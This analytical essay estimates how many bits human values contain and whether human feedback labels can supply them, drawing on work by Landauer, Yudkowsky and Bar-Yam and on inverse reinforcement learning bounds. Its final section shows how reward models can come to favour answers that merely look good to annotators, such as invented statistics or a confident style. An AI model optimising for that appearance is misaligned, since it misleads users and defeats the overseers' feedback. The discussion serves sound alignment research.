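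Both totals assume that people never forget. Landauer also did the calculation assuming that people gain 2 bits per second and lose a billionth of everything in memory each second. Memory would then level off at 2 billion bits, where losses would match gains. After 70 years, it would hold about 1.4 billion. Landauer also estimated the information in people's knowledge of words, multiplied it by 15 to cover different domains, and got 0.5 billion bits.

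All these results are within a factor of about three or four of 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. They depend on how well a session of concentrated study represents an ordinary waking hour. Tests of recall and recognition also miss much of what people learn as habits or skills, and people may learn some of their values that way.

At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a child would retain about 150 million bits in four years. The upper limits on explicit feedback are 0.2% to 0.5% of that. Including silence as feedback raises the total to 4 million bits, which is still less than 3%. Landauer's rate may be too high for small children, but even if they retained only a tenth as much, explicit feedback would be at most about 5% of it. These percentages are biased upwards because they count every reaction in full, as if the child forgot none.

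### What else a child learns from

Words alone offer a child far more information than approval does. At 5 bits per word, the speech that Hart and Risley counted contains 65 to 225 million bits over four years. That is 190 to 330 times the limit on explicit feedback in the same homes. Much of this speech is about food, toys, and other everyday things, but some describes what people did and whether they should have done it. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person has taken in 30 to 400 million words by age 20.

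Vision supplies much more raw data. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. The child retains almost none of it. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, would acquire only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits in 100 years.

Geoffrey Hinton, another AI researcher, has argued that people must learn mostly from perception without explicit feedback. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* quotes his reasoning that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but a life lasts only about 10⁹ seconds, so only the senses supply enough data to set that many connections. Zheng and Meister dispute that the number of synapses shows how much a person learns. They estimate that the brain's synapses could hold 10,000 times as much information as a person needs to store,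 so the brain may store it very inefficiently. The case that explicit feedback is a minor source of information is stronger when it relies on comparisons with what people hear and remember, because those don't depend on the number of synapses.

Unless a child's values take very few bits to describe, a child who receives a few hundred thousand bits of explicit feedback, many of them repeated, must get most of the content of those values from observation, language, and innate rewards such as comfort and the absence of pain. Even if the values were that simple, the child would need other information to interpret the feedback. A child who hears "no" after hitting a sibling has to work out that the problem was the hitting, not the noise or the location. Seeing the sibling cry makes that much easier.

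None of these totals measures how many bits it takes to learn values. A child may receive far more feedback than necessary, or too little to learn values without other sources. In Hart and Risley's study, some children received more than twice as many reactions as others, and the balance ranged from six affirmatives for every prohibition to two prohibitions for every affirmative. Yet they report that all the children learned to behave appropriately within their families.

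## Estimates of how many bits human values contain

The amount of feedback needed to learn human values depends on how much information they contain. Available estimates, converted to bits, range from under 100 to several trillion. The range is this wide mainly because some estimates measure a whole person, some measure knowledge about people, and others measure a list of priorities for someone who already understands the words in it.

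### A large number without a figure

The best-known claim about the size of human values, from Yudkowsky's AI Alignment Forum wiki page *Complexity of value*, gives no number. He argues that for an AI system to do the right thing without observing people further, its preferences would need to contain a large amount of data, measured by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces the data). His only indication of size is that the things people value won't fit into one page of Python code.

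The argument starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of nearly 40 things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, truth, friendship, freedom and adventure. Few of them seem to reduce to the others. Individual items are complicated too. Suppose a designer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulated world. Each time, the designer has to add a requirement that the earlier ones didn't imply.

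Yudkowsky also argues that no short rule is likely to generate all these requirements, because most strings of data have no short description. According to the page, fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. That is roughly the figure for saving 10 bits, but fewer than one string in 10²³ can be compressed by 10 bytes.

This step is the weakest, even with the stronger figure, because the calculation applies to strings chosen at random, and evolution and culture don't produce values at random. The digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them. The counting argument is a reason to distrust any particular simple theory of value, but it can't measure how long the right description is.

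The estimate also depends on what "values" means. If it means what people would endorse after long reflection, human values might be simpler than they appear. Someone might decide, for example, that boredom is just an emotion and not worth preserving for its own sake. But even simple moral theories leave a lot to specify. Maximising pleasure requires specifying which physical processes count as pleasure, whether two identical minds count twice, and how to compare infinite worlds.

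Human values could take very few bits to specify if computing power were unlimited. Yudkowsky imagines a Turing machine (a minimal computer) with 100 states that re-runs evolution, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one similar to humanity. The rule table for a two-symbol machine of that size takes about 1,700 bits. Yudkowsky excludes such programs from the thesis because they would need an unrealistic amount of computation and would create and destroy billions of minds. Every estimate of program length therefore needs a limit on how much computation the program may use.

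### The genome as an upper bound

Upper bounds usually start from the human genome. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone with a powerful enough computer could simulate people from their genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed them, some basic biochemistry and data about Earth. That person could then simulate whole societies and study them to work out human values to any precision. The post estimates that the input data would total roughly 10 gigabytes.

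The human genome makes up less than a tenth of that. It has about 3 billion base pairs with four possibilities each, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. According to the post, the true bound could be 10 to 100 times lower, because much of the genome probably has little effect on anything people value.

A forum estimate from the 2010s puts the information in human values at about 560 million bits, or 70 megabytes, which it gives as the size of the compressed human genome. The argument was that every creature roughly tries to maximise copies of its own genes, so a copy of the genome describes its values. People who use contraception are an obvious counterexample. The number is also doubtful, because it allows less than 0.2 bits per base pair, and lossless compression usually shrinks DNA far less than that would require.

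The simulation argument is sounder, but it covers only values that don't depend on history and social context, as the post acknowledges. People with nearly the same genes have held opposite views on slavery. If those views count as values, the description also needs information about the society a person grew up in.

*Human Civilization I*, Bar-Yam's textbook chapter on measuring complexity, estimates how much information it takes to describe all of a person's behaviour. Descriptions of animal behaviour run from a few pages for a fish to a few books for an ape. Bar-Yam extends this to about 30 books for a human, roughly the number of textbooks in a college education, which gives 100 million bits. An estimate based on the genome gives 10 billion bits, and allowing 1,000 bits for each of the billion seconds in a lifetime gives a trillion.

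Bar-Yam's final estimate for a complete description of a person is 10 billion bits, within a factor of 100. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, the lifetime figure would also fall to about 10 billion. Such a description would predict every preference label the person might give, so it must include their values, but it also includes how they walk, what they remember and what they know about football. Bar-Yam considers the compression built into language the largest source of uncertainty, because a book about human behaviour relies on readers who already know what its words mean.

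### Books about looking after people

The LessWrong post also gives a narrower estimate of how much information about people a slightly superhuman AI would need at the start to look after them tolerably well and keep improving. The estimate is 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, or 800 million to 8 trillion bits. It excludes anything developers would build anyway, such as a language model or a copy of the internet.

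The low estimate, about 100 megabytes, is the size of ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, which the post supposes would teach a capable reader to care for one species. The post reaches the same figure more loosely for parenting. A handful of good parenting books, about 10 megabytes with illustrations, can make a noticeable difference to how well someone raises children, so the post guesses that everything parents learn is ten times as much.

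The post's high estimate is based on an imagined library of a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, ergonomics, sociology and ecology. That is about 100 gigabytes of text, or perhaps a terabyte with many illustrations.

These are sizes on disk, and the text contains less information. Bar-Yam counts 3,000 characters per page and 1 bit per character. On that basis, the 20 books for zookeepers contain 60 million bits and the library of 10,000 books contains 30 billion. Without illustrations, the low end of the range falls by a factor of 13 and the high end by a factor of 27.

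A larger problem is that the books mostly contain facts about how to care for someone. Most of a veterinary textbook explains which treatments work for which diseases, and someone who wanted to harm animals could use the same book. The part about values, such as how much pain is worth accepting for a longer life, would fill far fewer pages. So the estimate largely measures knowledge that a capable AI would need whatever its goals were.

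The post suggests replacing most of the library with a bibliography of trusted sources and giving the AI some way to interpret them. Picking one book out of 100 million takes 27 bits, so a list of 10,000 books takes at most about 270,000 bits, around a hundred-thousandth of what the books contain. This count excludes the means of interpretation, which the post treats mostly as something developers would need to build anyway.

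The estimate isn't an upper limit either. Its low end is for an AI that meets the standard of a good zoo, assuming people would complain and the AI would listen. The post says a complete model of human values in a usable form might be "truly vast".

### What the genome can specify directly

Only part of the genome's 6 billion bits can be about motivation, and that part may be small because genes can't easily refer to anything a brain learns. For example, they can't wire a fear response to an adult's concept of death in advance, because where that concept forms in the brain depends on development and experience. They can attach responses to signals that arrive in predictable places, for instance by connecting a crude detector for cute faces to cells in the retina. People blind from birth have differently organised brains but still care about others, which is hard to explain if that care depends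 on wiring to a fixed location.

If this is right, the genome supplies a learning system and some simple rewards, and people learn to care about fairness or their reputation. But a simple rule can pick out something complicated. For example, a young bird that follows the first large moving thing it sees usually becomes attached to its mother. Evolution could also build on systems that regulated hunger and temperature long before complex brains existed.

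Another forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, mentions a rough size for these rewards. The researcher Steven Byrnes describes the brain's innate "steering system" as equivalent to thousands of lines of pseudocode. At 5,000 lines, 40 characters per line and 1 bit per character, that would be 200,000 bits.

A commenter on the post objects that a short reward function doesn't limit the complexity of what a brain learns from it. Developers can train an AI on a simple objective and get something complicated, because the training data are complicated. In terms of program length, anyone who had the reward function, the learning rule and a record of the person's experience could reproduce the person's values by re-running the learning. So

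K(values) ≤ K(reward function) + K(learning rule) + K(experience) + a constant.

The experience term is by far the largest. By Hart and Risley's counts, the speech a child hears in four years contains hundreds of times as many bits as the innate rewards. This makes the bound very loose, since most of what a child hears has nothing to do with values. The commenter doubts that human values are simple, but thinks they can't be large enough to use up all the brain's spare capacity. Landauer's estimate of long-term memory would put that limit at about a billion bits.

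### Knowledge of a language as a comparison

Values are hard to separate from everything else a person learns, more so than language. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how many bits a person must learn to know English. The estimate for each part of the language is the uncertainty of a learner who starts with few assumptions, minus the uncertainty an adult still has.

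| Part of the language | Low estimate, bits | Best guess, bits | High estimate, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sound of each word | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meaning of each word | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Almost all of the total comes from word meanings, the least certain part. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space. They compare how far apart related and unrelated words are in WordNet, a database of English words, and conclude that learning a word narrows each dimension by about 1 bit. At 300 bits each, the meanings of 40,000 words and idioms add up to 12 million bits.

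Their formula appears to give half the correct number of bits. Narrowing a normal distribution from standard deviation R to r removes log₂(R/r) bits per dimension, but they count only half of that. Correcting this would raise their best guess for meanings to 24 million bits, which is still below their high estimate.

The low estimate for meanings is the most useful one for thinking about values. It assumes the learner already has all 40,000 concepts and only has to learn which word names which concept. There are 40,000! ways to pair them, so this takes log₂(40,000!) bits, or about 14 bits per word instead of 300. Learning a concept therefore takes about 20 times as much information as identifying one the learner already has.

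At 300 bits each, the 40 concepts on Frankena's list would take 12,000 bits. A learner who already had these concepts among 40,000 others would need only about 15 bits to pick out each one, or 600 bits in total. Giving each concept a fixed weight, accurate to about 1%, would take 7 bits per concept, or another 280 bits.

These totals are probably too low. An ordinary speaker's understanding of "just distribution" isn't precise enough to settle a dispute about taxes, and people weigh freedom against security differently in a war than in peacetime. If each of the 40 weights depended separately on which of 1,000 situations a person was in, the weights alone would take 280,000 bits. The total depends more on how much the weights vary between situations than on the length of the list.

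### How many dimensions values have

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* considers how many dimensions human values have. The post argues that people can learn each other's values only because evolution restricted motivation to a few dimensions. It uses a theorem about learning from demonstrations to show how having many dimensions would make values harder to learn.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward in any situation is a weighted sum of k known features. For a driver, these might include which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. A learner watches m complete demonstrations by an expert, averages how much of each feature the expert accumulates, and finds behaviour that matches those averages. Each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, so γ = 0.99 means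 looking ahead about 100 steps. Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner's total reward will be within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The post sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for k = 10 and 21 billion for k = 1,000. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces these to 1.2 million and 212 million. The post concludes that learning complex values is hopeless if it takes "at least 20 billion samples".

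But the theorem only gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer. For a simulated grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a billion demonstrations at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, but a few brought the learner close to the expert's performance. In a driving simulator, the learner imitated each of five driving styles after a single two-minute demonstration.

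A later proof removes most of the effect of k. Abbeel and Ng require the errors on all k features to be small when combined, so each one has to be smaller when there are more features. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use the fact that the weights add up to 1. The error in the reward then can't exceed the largest error on any one feature, however many features there are. Their condition is

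m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is a third of ε if the other approximations are exact. They believe that this part of their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

The post also uses a much stricter tolerance than the 10% it states. The theorem allows rewards of up to 1 per step, which add up to a maximum discounted total of 100 when γ = 0.99, so the post's ε = 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance would be ε = 10. The table shows the recalculated number of demonstrations that are enough, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05.

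| Formula and tolerance | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, 0.1% of maximum reward | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Syed and Schapire, 0.1% | 108 million | 191 million |
| Abbeel and Ng, 10% | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, 10% | 11,000 | 19,000 |

With the better proof and the intended tolerance, 19,000 demonstrations are enough for 1,000 features, about a millionth of the post's figure. Going from 10 features to 1,000 less than doubles the number of demonstrations needed. Syed and Schapire assume that the developer knows whether each feature is good or bad. Dropping this assumption roughly doubles the number of features, which raises the number of demonstrations by only 6% to 12%.

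Estimates that count demonstrations can't be compared directly with estimates in bits. If the features are known in advance, specifying each feature's weight to about 1% accuracy takes 7 bits, so 10 features take 70 bits and 1,000 features take 7,000.

#### Whether a direction describes a concept

The post's evidence that values have few dimensions comes largely from language models. In one experiment it cites, just four components of the change that preference training makes inside a model reproduced nearly the whole effect. A commenter adds that training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful medical advice, and that one or a few directions in the model's internal state often control this whole pattern. The model seems to have something like a general scale from good to bad.

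Another commenter replies that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" as well. Still, no one could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The number measures how strongly the current text involves elephants, and it means something only because the rest of the model already represents them. The same is true of a direction that measures goodness. Counting such directions gives the number of weights left to set once a learner has the concepts, but not the number of bits in the concepts.

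The commenter who raised the point about insecure code accepts this and suggests a different limit. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits. If such a model represents goodness reasonably well, a description of goodness fits into that space along with everything else the model encodes. This limit is even looser than the genome's, but it requires only an ordinary amount of computation. The weak step in the argument is the assumption that the model's representation of goodness is close enough to people's.

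The post proposes a test of its claim that values have about 10 dimensions. If the claim is right, a model that predicts people's choices should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. Reward models keep improving for far longer, and Meta's were still gaining accuracy at 2.9 million comparisons. This is evidence against the claim, at least for preferences pooled across many people and topics. It isn't decisive, because reward models also need labels to learn how to recognise qualities such as accuracy, even if only a few qualities matter.

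### How tolerated error changes the count

All of these numbers depend on how accurate a description has to be. For a fixed set of weights, halving the error on a weight takes one more bit, so 1,000 weights take about 3,300 bits at an accuracy of one part in 10 and about 10,000 bits at one part in 1,000. The number of demonstrations needed grows faster. Both formulas above contain 1/ε², so cutting the tolerated error tenfold multiplies the number of demonstrations by 100.

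Yes/no preferences behave like noisy labels. If the preferences are independent and equally important, a description that may get a fraction D of them wrong needs 1 − h(D) bits per preference, where h is the binary entropy function. Allowing 1% errors saves 8% of the bits, and allowing 10% saves 47%.

The savings are much larger if some preferences matter far more than others. Suppose each quantity's share of the variation in reward falls with the square of its rank (a 1/j² law), so that the tenth accounts for a hundredth as much as the first. Six quantities then account for 90% of the variation, about 60 for 99%, and about 600 for 99.9%. The effective dimension, d, therefore depends partly on how much error is acceptable. If the shares fall more slowly with rank, d grows faster as the acceptable error shrinks.

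Yudkowsky thinks that human values are fragile, meaning that small omissions can be disastrous. He suggests that an AI given 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of human values might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. The missing 50 bytes might be the part requiring that someone is conscious to enjoy the result. He compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend.

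*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* disputes this, arguing that in medicine or parenting a few mistakes are quickly fatal but most details matter less. The author guesses that bad parents are right about 90% of what matters in raising children, and that the range above 99% separates good parents from perfect ones. The author also imagines human explorers reviving an extinct alien species, using its books and a language model trained on its internet. He gives better than even odds that the humans would soon be raising the alien children better than abusive alien parents would, and less than a 10% chance that an early mistake would kill all the children.

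The two sides imagine different uses for the description. The alien children can complain, and their carers want to do better, so an omission is a problem only until someone notices it. Yudkowsky's AI pursues a fixed goal as far as it can, which may lead it into the cases the missing part should have covered. A developer who can correct mistakes later therefore needs fewer bits at the start than one who must get everything right the first time.

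The table lists all the estimates in bits. The high ones count all the information in a person, a genome or a library, of which values are only a part. The lowest count only the information still needed to specify values once a learner has the right concepts. All conversions to bits use the figures and assumptions above.

| Estimate | Bits | What it measures | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's thesis | "Large" | Preferences of an AI that can't consult people | Treats values like a random string |
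| Program that re-runs evolution | About 1,700 | Values, given unlimited computation | Nobody has such a program |
| Ten weights | 70 | Priorities among known features | Reward models keep learning for longer than this predicts |
| 1,000 weights | 7,000 | Priorities among known features | The number 1,000 is an assumption |
| Frankena's list, concepts known | 600 | Which concepts matter, without weights | Ordinary concepts may be too vague |
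| Frankena's list, concepts unknown | 12,000 | The concepts themselves, without weights | Assumes 300 bits per concept |
| Innate rewards | 200,000 | What the genome builds in | Doesn't limit what people learn |
| Knowledge of English | 12.5 million (0.8–41 million) | A language, as a comparison | Size of a word's meaning |
| Compressed genome | 560 million | A human body and brain | Doubtful compression |
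| Full genome | 6 billion | A human body and brain | Leaves out culture |
| Books on care, size on disk | 800 million–8 trillion | Knowledge needed to look after people | Mostly facts, not values |
| Books on care, text at 1 bit per character | 60 million–30 billion | The same, without illustrations | Mostly facts, not values |
| Bar-Yam's whole person | 100 million–1 trillion | All of a person's behaviour | Text relies on shared knowledge |
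| Language model with 8 billion parameters | 64 billion | Everything the model knows | Its idea of goodness may be wrong |

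## Whether feedback can supply the bits that values require

The table compares the number of bits in three amounts of feedback with eight estimates of how many bits it would take to describe values, or something close to them. "73 times" means the feedback contains 73 times the bits required, and "1/24" means it contains a twenty-fourth. The ratios are calculated from earlier estimates and assume 0.20 bits per label for Anthropic's comparisons, which fits its measured agreement rate, and 0.36 bits for the other labels. They count repeated information each time it appears.

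| Requirement | Bits | Anthropic's 2022 comparisons (32,000 bits) | Meta's labels for Llama 2 (511,000 bits) | One annotator's working life (1.7 million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankena's list, concepts known | 600 | 53 times | 850 times | 2,900 times |
| 1,000 weights on known features | 7,000 | 4.6 times | 73 times | 250 times |
| Frankena's list, concepts unknown | 12,000 | 2.7 times | 43 times | 140 times |
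| Innate rewards | 200,000 | 1/6 | 2.6 times | 8.6 times |
| Knowledge of English, as a comparison | 12.5 million | 1/390 | 1/24 | 1/7 |
| Text of 20 books on animal care | 60 million | 1/1,900 | 1/120 | 1/35 |
| Human genome | 6 billion | 1/190,000 | 1/12,000 | 1/3,500 |
| Bar-Yam's whole person | 10 billion | 1/310,000 | 1/20,000 | 1/5,800 |

The figures for how many bits values require differ by a factor of 17 million, while those for how many bits feedback supplies differ by a factor of about 50. Whether feedback falls short therefore depends almost entirely on which figure for the requirement is right.

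The large surpluses near the top of the table are misleading, because labels can't provide more information about a reward function than the initial uncertainty about it. Anything beyond that is repetition. If the reward function has 1,000 weights, the earlier bound for logistic labels limits Meta's 1.4 million labels to about 5,000 bits, or 5 bits per weight, which is enough to fix each weight to about one part in 32. The table's requirement of 7,000 bits assumes an accuracy of about 1%, so the labels fall slightly short of it, even though the table shows a 73-fold surplus.

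### The smallest possible error

Fano's inequality converts a shortage of bits into a minimum error rate. Suppose a developer starts with M equally likely candidate value systems, and the labels carry I bits about which one is right. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ M − I bits on average. The developer picks a candidate and is wrong with probability P. To remove the remaining uncertainty, someone who knew the answer would need at most 1 bit to say whether the pick was right. If it was wrong, they would need at most log₂ M more bits to name the right candidate. So log₂ M − I ≤ 1 + P log₂ M, which rearranges to

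P ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

If each of n labels carries at most c bits, I is at most nc. In the twenty-questions example, log₂ M is 20. With c = 0.36, the developer has at least a 77% chance of picking the wrong candidate after 10 labels, 59% after 20, and 23% after 40. This minimum reaches zero at 53 labels, where the inequality no longer rules out picking the right candidate with certainty but doesn't guarantee it.

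If values take 12.5 million bits to describe, Fano's inequality implies that Meta's labels leave at least a 96% chance of picking the wrong candidate. But the inequality counts even a trivial departure from the right candidate as an error. Suppose the 12.5 million bits are independent yes/no preferences of equal importance. With 511,000 bits, the best possible description would get about 38% of them wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The loss would be smaller if some preferences mattered far more than others.

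### A floor that more labels can't lower

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) models feedback as the result of two steps. What a person truly wants shapes an internal judgment, which shapes the feedback. Each step has a limited capacity, and the feedback can't carry more information about what the person wants than the smaller capacity allows. Cao uses Fano's inequality to argue that this limit sets a floor on error, which more labels can't lower.

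The theorem considers M possible targets, each with its own best action. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right action loses at most ε and any wrong one loses at least ε + Δ. If the feedback has a capacity of C bits, the average loss is at least

(ε + Δ)(1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M),

or zero if this is negative. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. Cao concludes that more data alone can't bring the loss below this floor while the capacity and the complexity of people's values stay fixed.

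The number of labels does not appear because the system gets only one message about each target, consisting of a piece of feedback and its context. The system then acts and incurs a loss that depends on that target. When Cao analyses a whole dataset, every sample has a newly drawn target. The system can learn from earlier labels how people express themselves, but those labels carry no information about the next target.

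This setup suits an assistant that must infer what a user wants today from one short request, but not a reward model that learns one lasting set of values from a million labels. With 2²⁰ candidates, a single label carrying 0.36 bits, and a loss of 1 for any wrong choice, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate of 93%. If 1,000 such labels all concern the same target, that minimum falls to zero.

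Even with a single message, the floor can be very low. In Cao's ranking example, the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Two rankings of nine answers may differ in just one of 36 pairs, so Δ is 1/36. If a message carries 3.6 bits about the ranking, the theorem guarantees only that at least about 2% of pairs will be wrong, whereas a random ranking would get half of them wrong on average.

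Xing proves a bound for a single fixed reward function, in which information adds up over labels:

P ≥ 1 − (d₁ + … + dₙ + 1)/log₂ M.

Here each d is the most evidence, in bits, that a label can supply on average for one candidate over another. The bound holds even if the developer chooses each comparison after seeing the earlier labels. For small reward gaps, d is proportional to the square of the attention multiplier β.

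Suppose every candidate gives each pair of answers a reward gap between −½ and ½. At full attention (β = 1), each label then adds at most 0.18 bits of information about which candidate is right. Finding the right candidate among 2²⁰ with at most a 10% chance of error takes at least about 94 labels, or 9,400 if β is 0.1. More labels keep lowering Xing's minimum chance of error as long as they carry some information about which candidate is right.

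A fixed floor returns if annotators misjudge their own values in the same way every time. All their labels then come from one mistaken judgment H, so together the labels can't carry more information about U than H does. Cao's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each sample passes through the two steps independently.

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) derives another floor from differences in memory. An agent with little memory can't distinguish some situations that an agent with more memory can. In one test problem, the sender distinguished 40 kinds of situation and the receiver only 7, so messages had to supply the missing distinctions. If all kinds are equally common, this takes log₂ 40 − log₂ 7, or about 2.5 bits per step, which the paper rounds up to 3. A measure of how much of the sender's intent was lost stayed above 0.73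 when the rate was below that floor, and fell to 0.52 when it was above.

Nixon applies this theory to human feedback but says that it gives "scaling forms but not computable numerical bounds for real systems". Computing a bound would require counting the distinctions that a person or a large model can make. Nixon adds that the bound includes distinctions that don't affect value, so the true minimum could be much lower. The paper's list of applications also treats the AI as the sender and the person as the receiver, whereas preference labels go from the person to the AI.

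Nixon also found that the receiver's existing knowledge can greatly reduce the required rate. In one small environment, conveying everything took 2.39 bits per step if the sender ignored that knowledge, but 0.08 if the sender used it.

### What a pretrained model already contains

A reward model also starts with knowledge from its pretrained language model, so labels only need to supply the additional bits required to specify people's values, which is the conditional complexity of those values given the language model. Pretraining may already supply much of the information included in the table's largest requirements.

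The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives rough figures for GPT-4 of 10¹³ training tokens and 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits. That capacity is about 60 million times the information in Meta's labels and 3,000 times Bar-Yam's estimate for a whole person. Most of it has nothing to do with values, but language models learn from text that includes novels, advice columns and arguments about ethics.

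A comment on *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that specifying human values takes far fewer bits given a snapshot of the internet. The post itself suggests that developers could repeatedly ask a language model how happy people would be under certain conditions and what they would complain about most, then collect statistics on its answers.

The remaining requirement could be small. Suppose a pretrained model has 10 million internal features, such as honesty, rudeness or the presence of a date, and people's values depend on 100 of them. Listing those 100 features in order takes about 2,325 bits, but the order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(100!), or about 525 bits, and leaves about 1,800. Giving each feature a weight accurate to about 1% adds another 700 bits. The total is about 2,500 bits, the information in about 6,900 labels at 0.36 bits each, or 0.5% of Meta's labels.

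The number of bits needed depends more on how many features matter than on how many are available. Choosing 100 features from 100 million instead of 10 million would take only about 330 more bits. If 10,000 of the 10 million features mattered, choosing them would take about 114,000 bits, still less than a quarter of Meta's total.

The 6,900 labels are a minimum, because ordinary comparisons rarely divide the remaining candidates evenly and may carry little information about rare features. The example also assumes the model already has an accurate feature for everything people care about.

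### How small an update can be

Experiments with a training method called LoRA give some evidence that changing a pretrained model's behaviour takes little information. LoRA keeps the model's original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The width of these matrices, called the rank, determines how many parameters the developer trains.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that rank-1 LoRA worked as well as training all the weights when models learned maths by reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines had expected this from counting bits. If each attempt at a problem yields one bit, for whether the answer is right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in a Llama model with 8 billion.

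Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the update much further. They trained a few numbers that scale fixed random matrices, which adjust the model along its strongest existing directions. With 13 trained numbers, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. When trained to imitate worked solutions instead, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues also cite work in which reinforcement learning succeeded with a single training example under certain conditions.

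The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is enough to describe a model that scores 91%, given the pretrained model and a short program that generates the random matrices. To find those bits, the researchers went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, using up to 90,000 bits of right-or-wrong rewards. So a small update doesn't mean that a few labels are enough to find it.

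The size of the update needed also depends on the starting model. Across six maths tests, updating 196 parameters gave the same Qwen model 87% of the improvement from full training, but gave a maths-focused Qwen model of the same size only 29%. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need smaller updates, and they suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also list a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another project's tests, so some of the rise from 76% may come from answering in the expected format.

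Low rank can have causes other than a shortage of information. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) points out that each token's contribution to the training signal for a weight matrix has rank 1, and treats this as support for its finding that one direction dominates the change in the matrix. Rank-1 contributions don't fully explain the finding, because the average of many different rank-1 matrices usually has a higher rank.

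More parameters can make training fail. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a Qwen model scored 79.3% on hard maths problems with rank 1, 73.1% with rank 64, and 4.7% with rank 128. *Structure Over Scale* attributes the collapse to unstable training. The best rank in an experiment is therefore a poor measure of how many bits the task requires.

All of these experiments used maths problems with answers that a program can check. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites an experiment on preferences, in which four components reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training but accounted for only about 15% of the variance. The remaining variance may be noise, or it may matter in rare cases that the test didn't include.

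The maths results show that a small update can bring out a skill that a pretrained model largely has already, but the model may not represent people's values as well as it represents school maths. Those experiments also based rewards on an automatic check against the correct answer, while preference labels can contain the same human mistake thousands of times.

### Enough bits, but the wrong ones

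A developer can collect far more bits than values require and still lack some of the required ones. In the twenty-questions example, suppose that 3 of the 20 preferences concern flaws that annotators never notice, such as invented statistics. A million labels can settle the other 17 preferences, but eight candidates would remain equally likely. The developer would then have a 7 in 8 chance of picking the wrong one, even after collecting more labels.

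More labels of the same kind can fix a shortage of bits, but they can't help if annotators always respond to how good an answer looks. If two reward functions predict the same labels and differ only in whether an unnoticed flaw matters, each label carries zero bits about which one is right.

Preference data don't necessarily reveal annotators' biases. Xing shows that a Bradley–Terry model can fit annotators' choices exactly even if they favour certain styles, as long as each answer's style adds a fixed bonus to its score. The fitted score is then the part of the reward that annotators notice plus the bonus. Suppose an accurate answer is truly 2 points better than an inaccurate one, but annotators notice only half the difference. If the inaccurate answer gets a 1.5-point bonus for sounding confident, the reward model scores it half a point higher.

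Labels can also be evidence for the wrong reward function. Suppose one candidate scores answers by how good they are, and another by how good they look to annotators. The two agree on 99% of pairs, and on the other 1% a hidden flaw fools the annotators. If random errors affect 16.1% of labels, each label on a flawed pair supplies an average of 1.6 bits of evidence for "looks good". Averaged over all pairs, that is 0.016 bits per label.

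At that rate, about 6,200 labels would cancel a 100-bit head start for "good" (starting odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1). Meta's 1.4 million labels would supply about 23,000 bits in favour of "looks good". These figures assume that training weighs evidence perfectly, which real training doesn't. But they still show a weakness in the argument from pretraining, because a pretrained model may represent what people find convincing as well as what is good, and training on labels favours whichever predicts the labels better.

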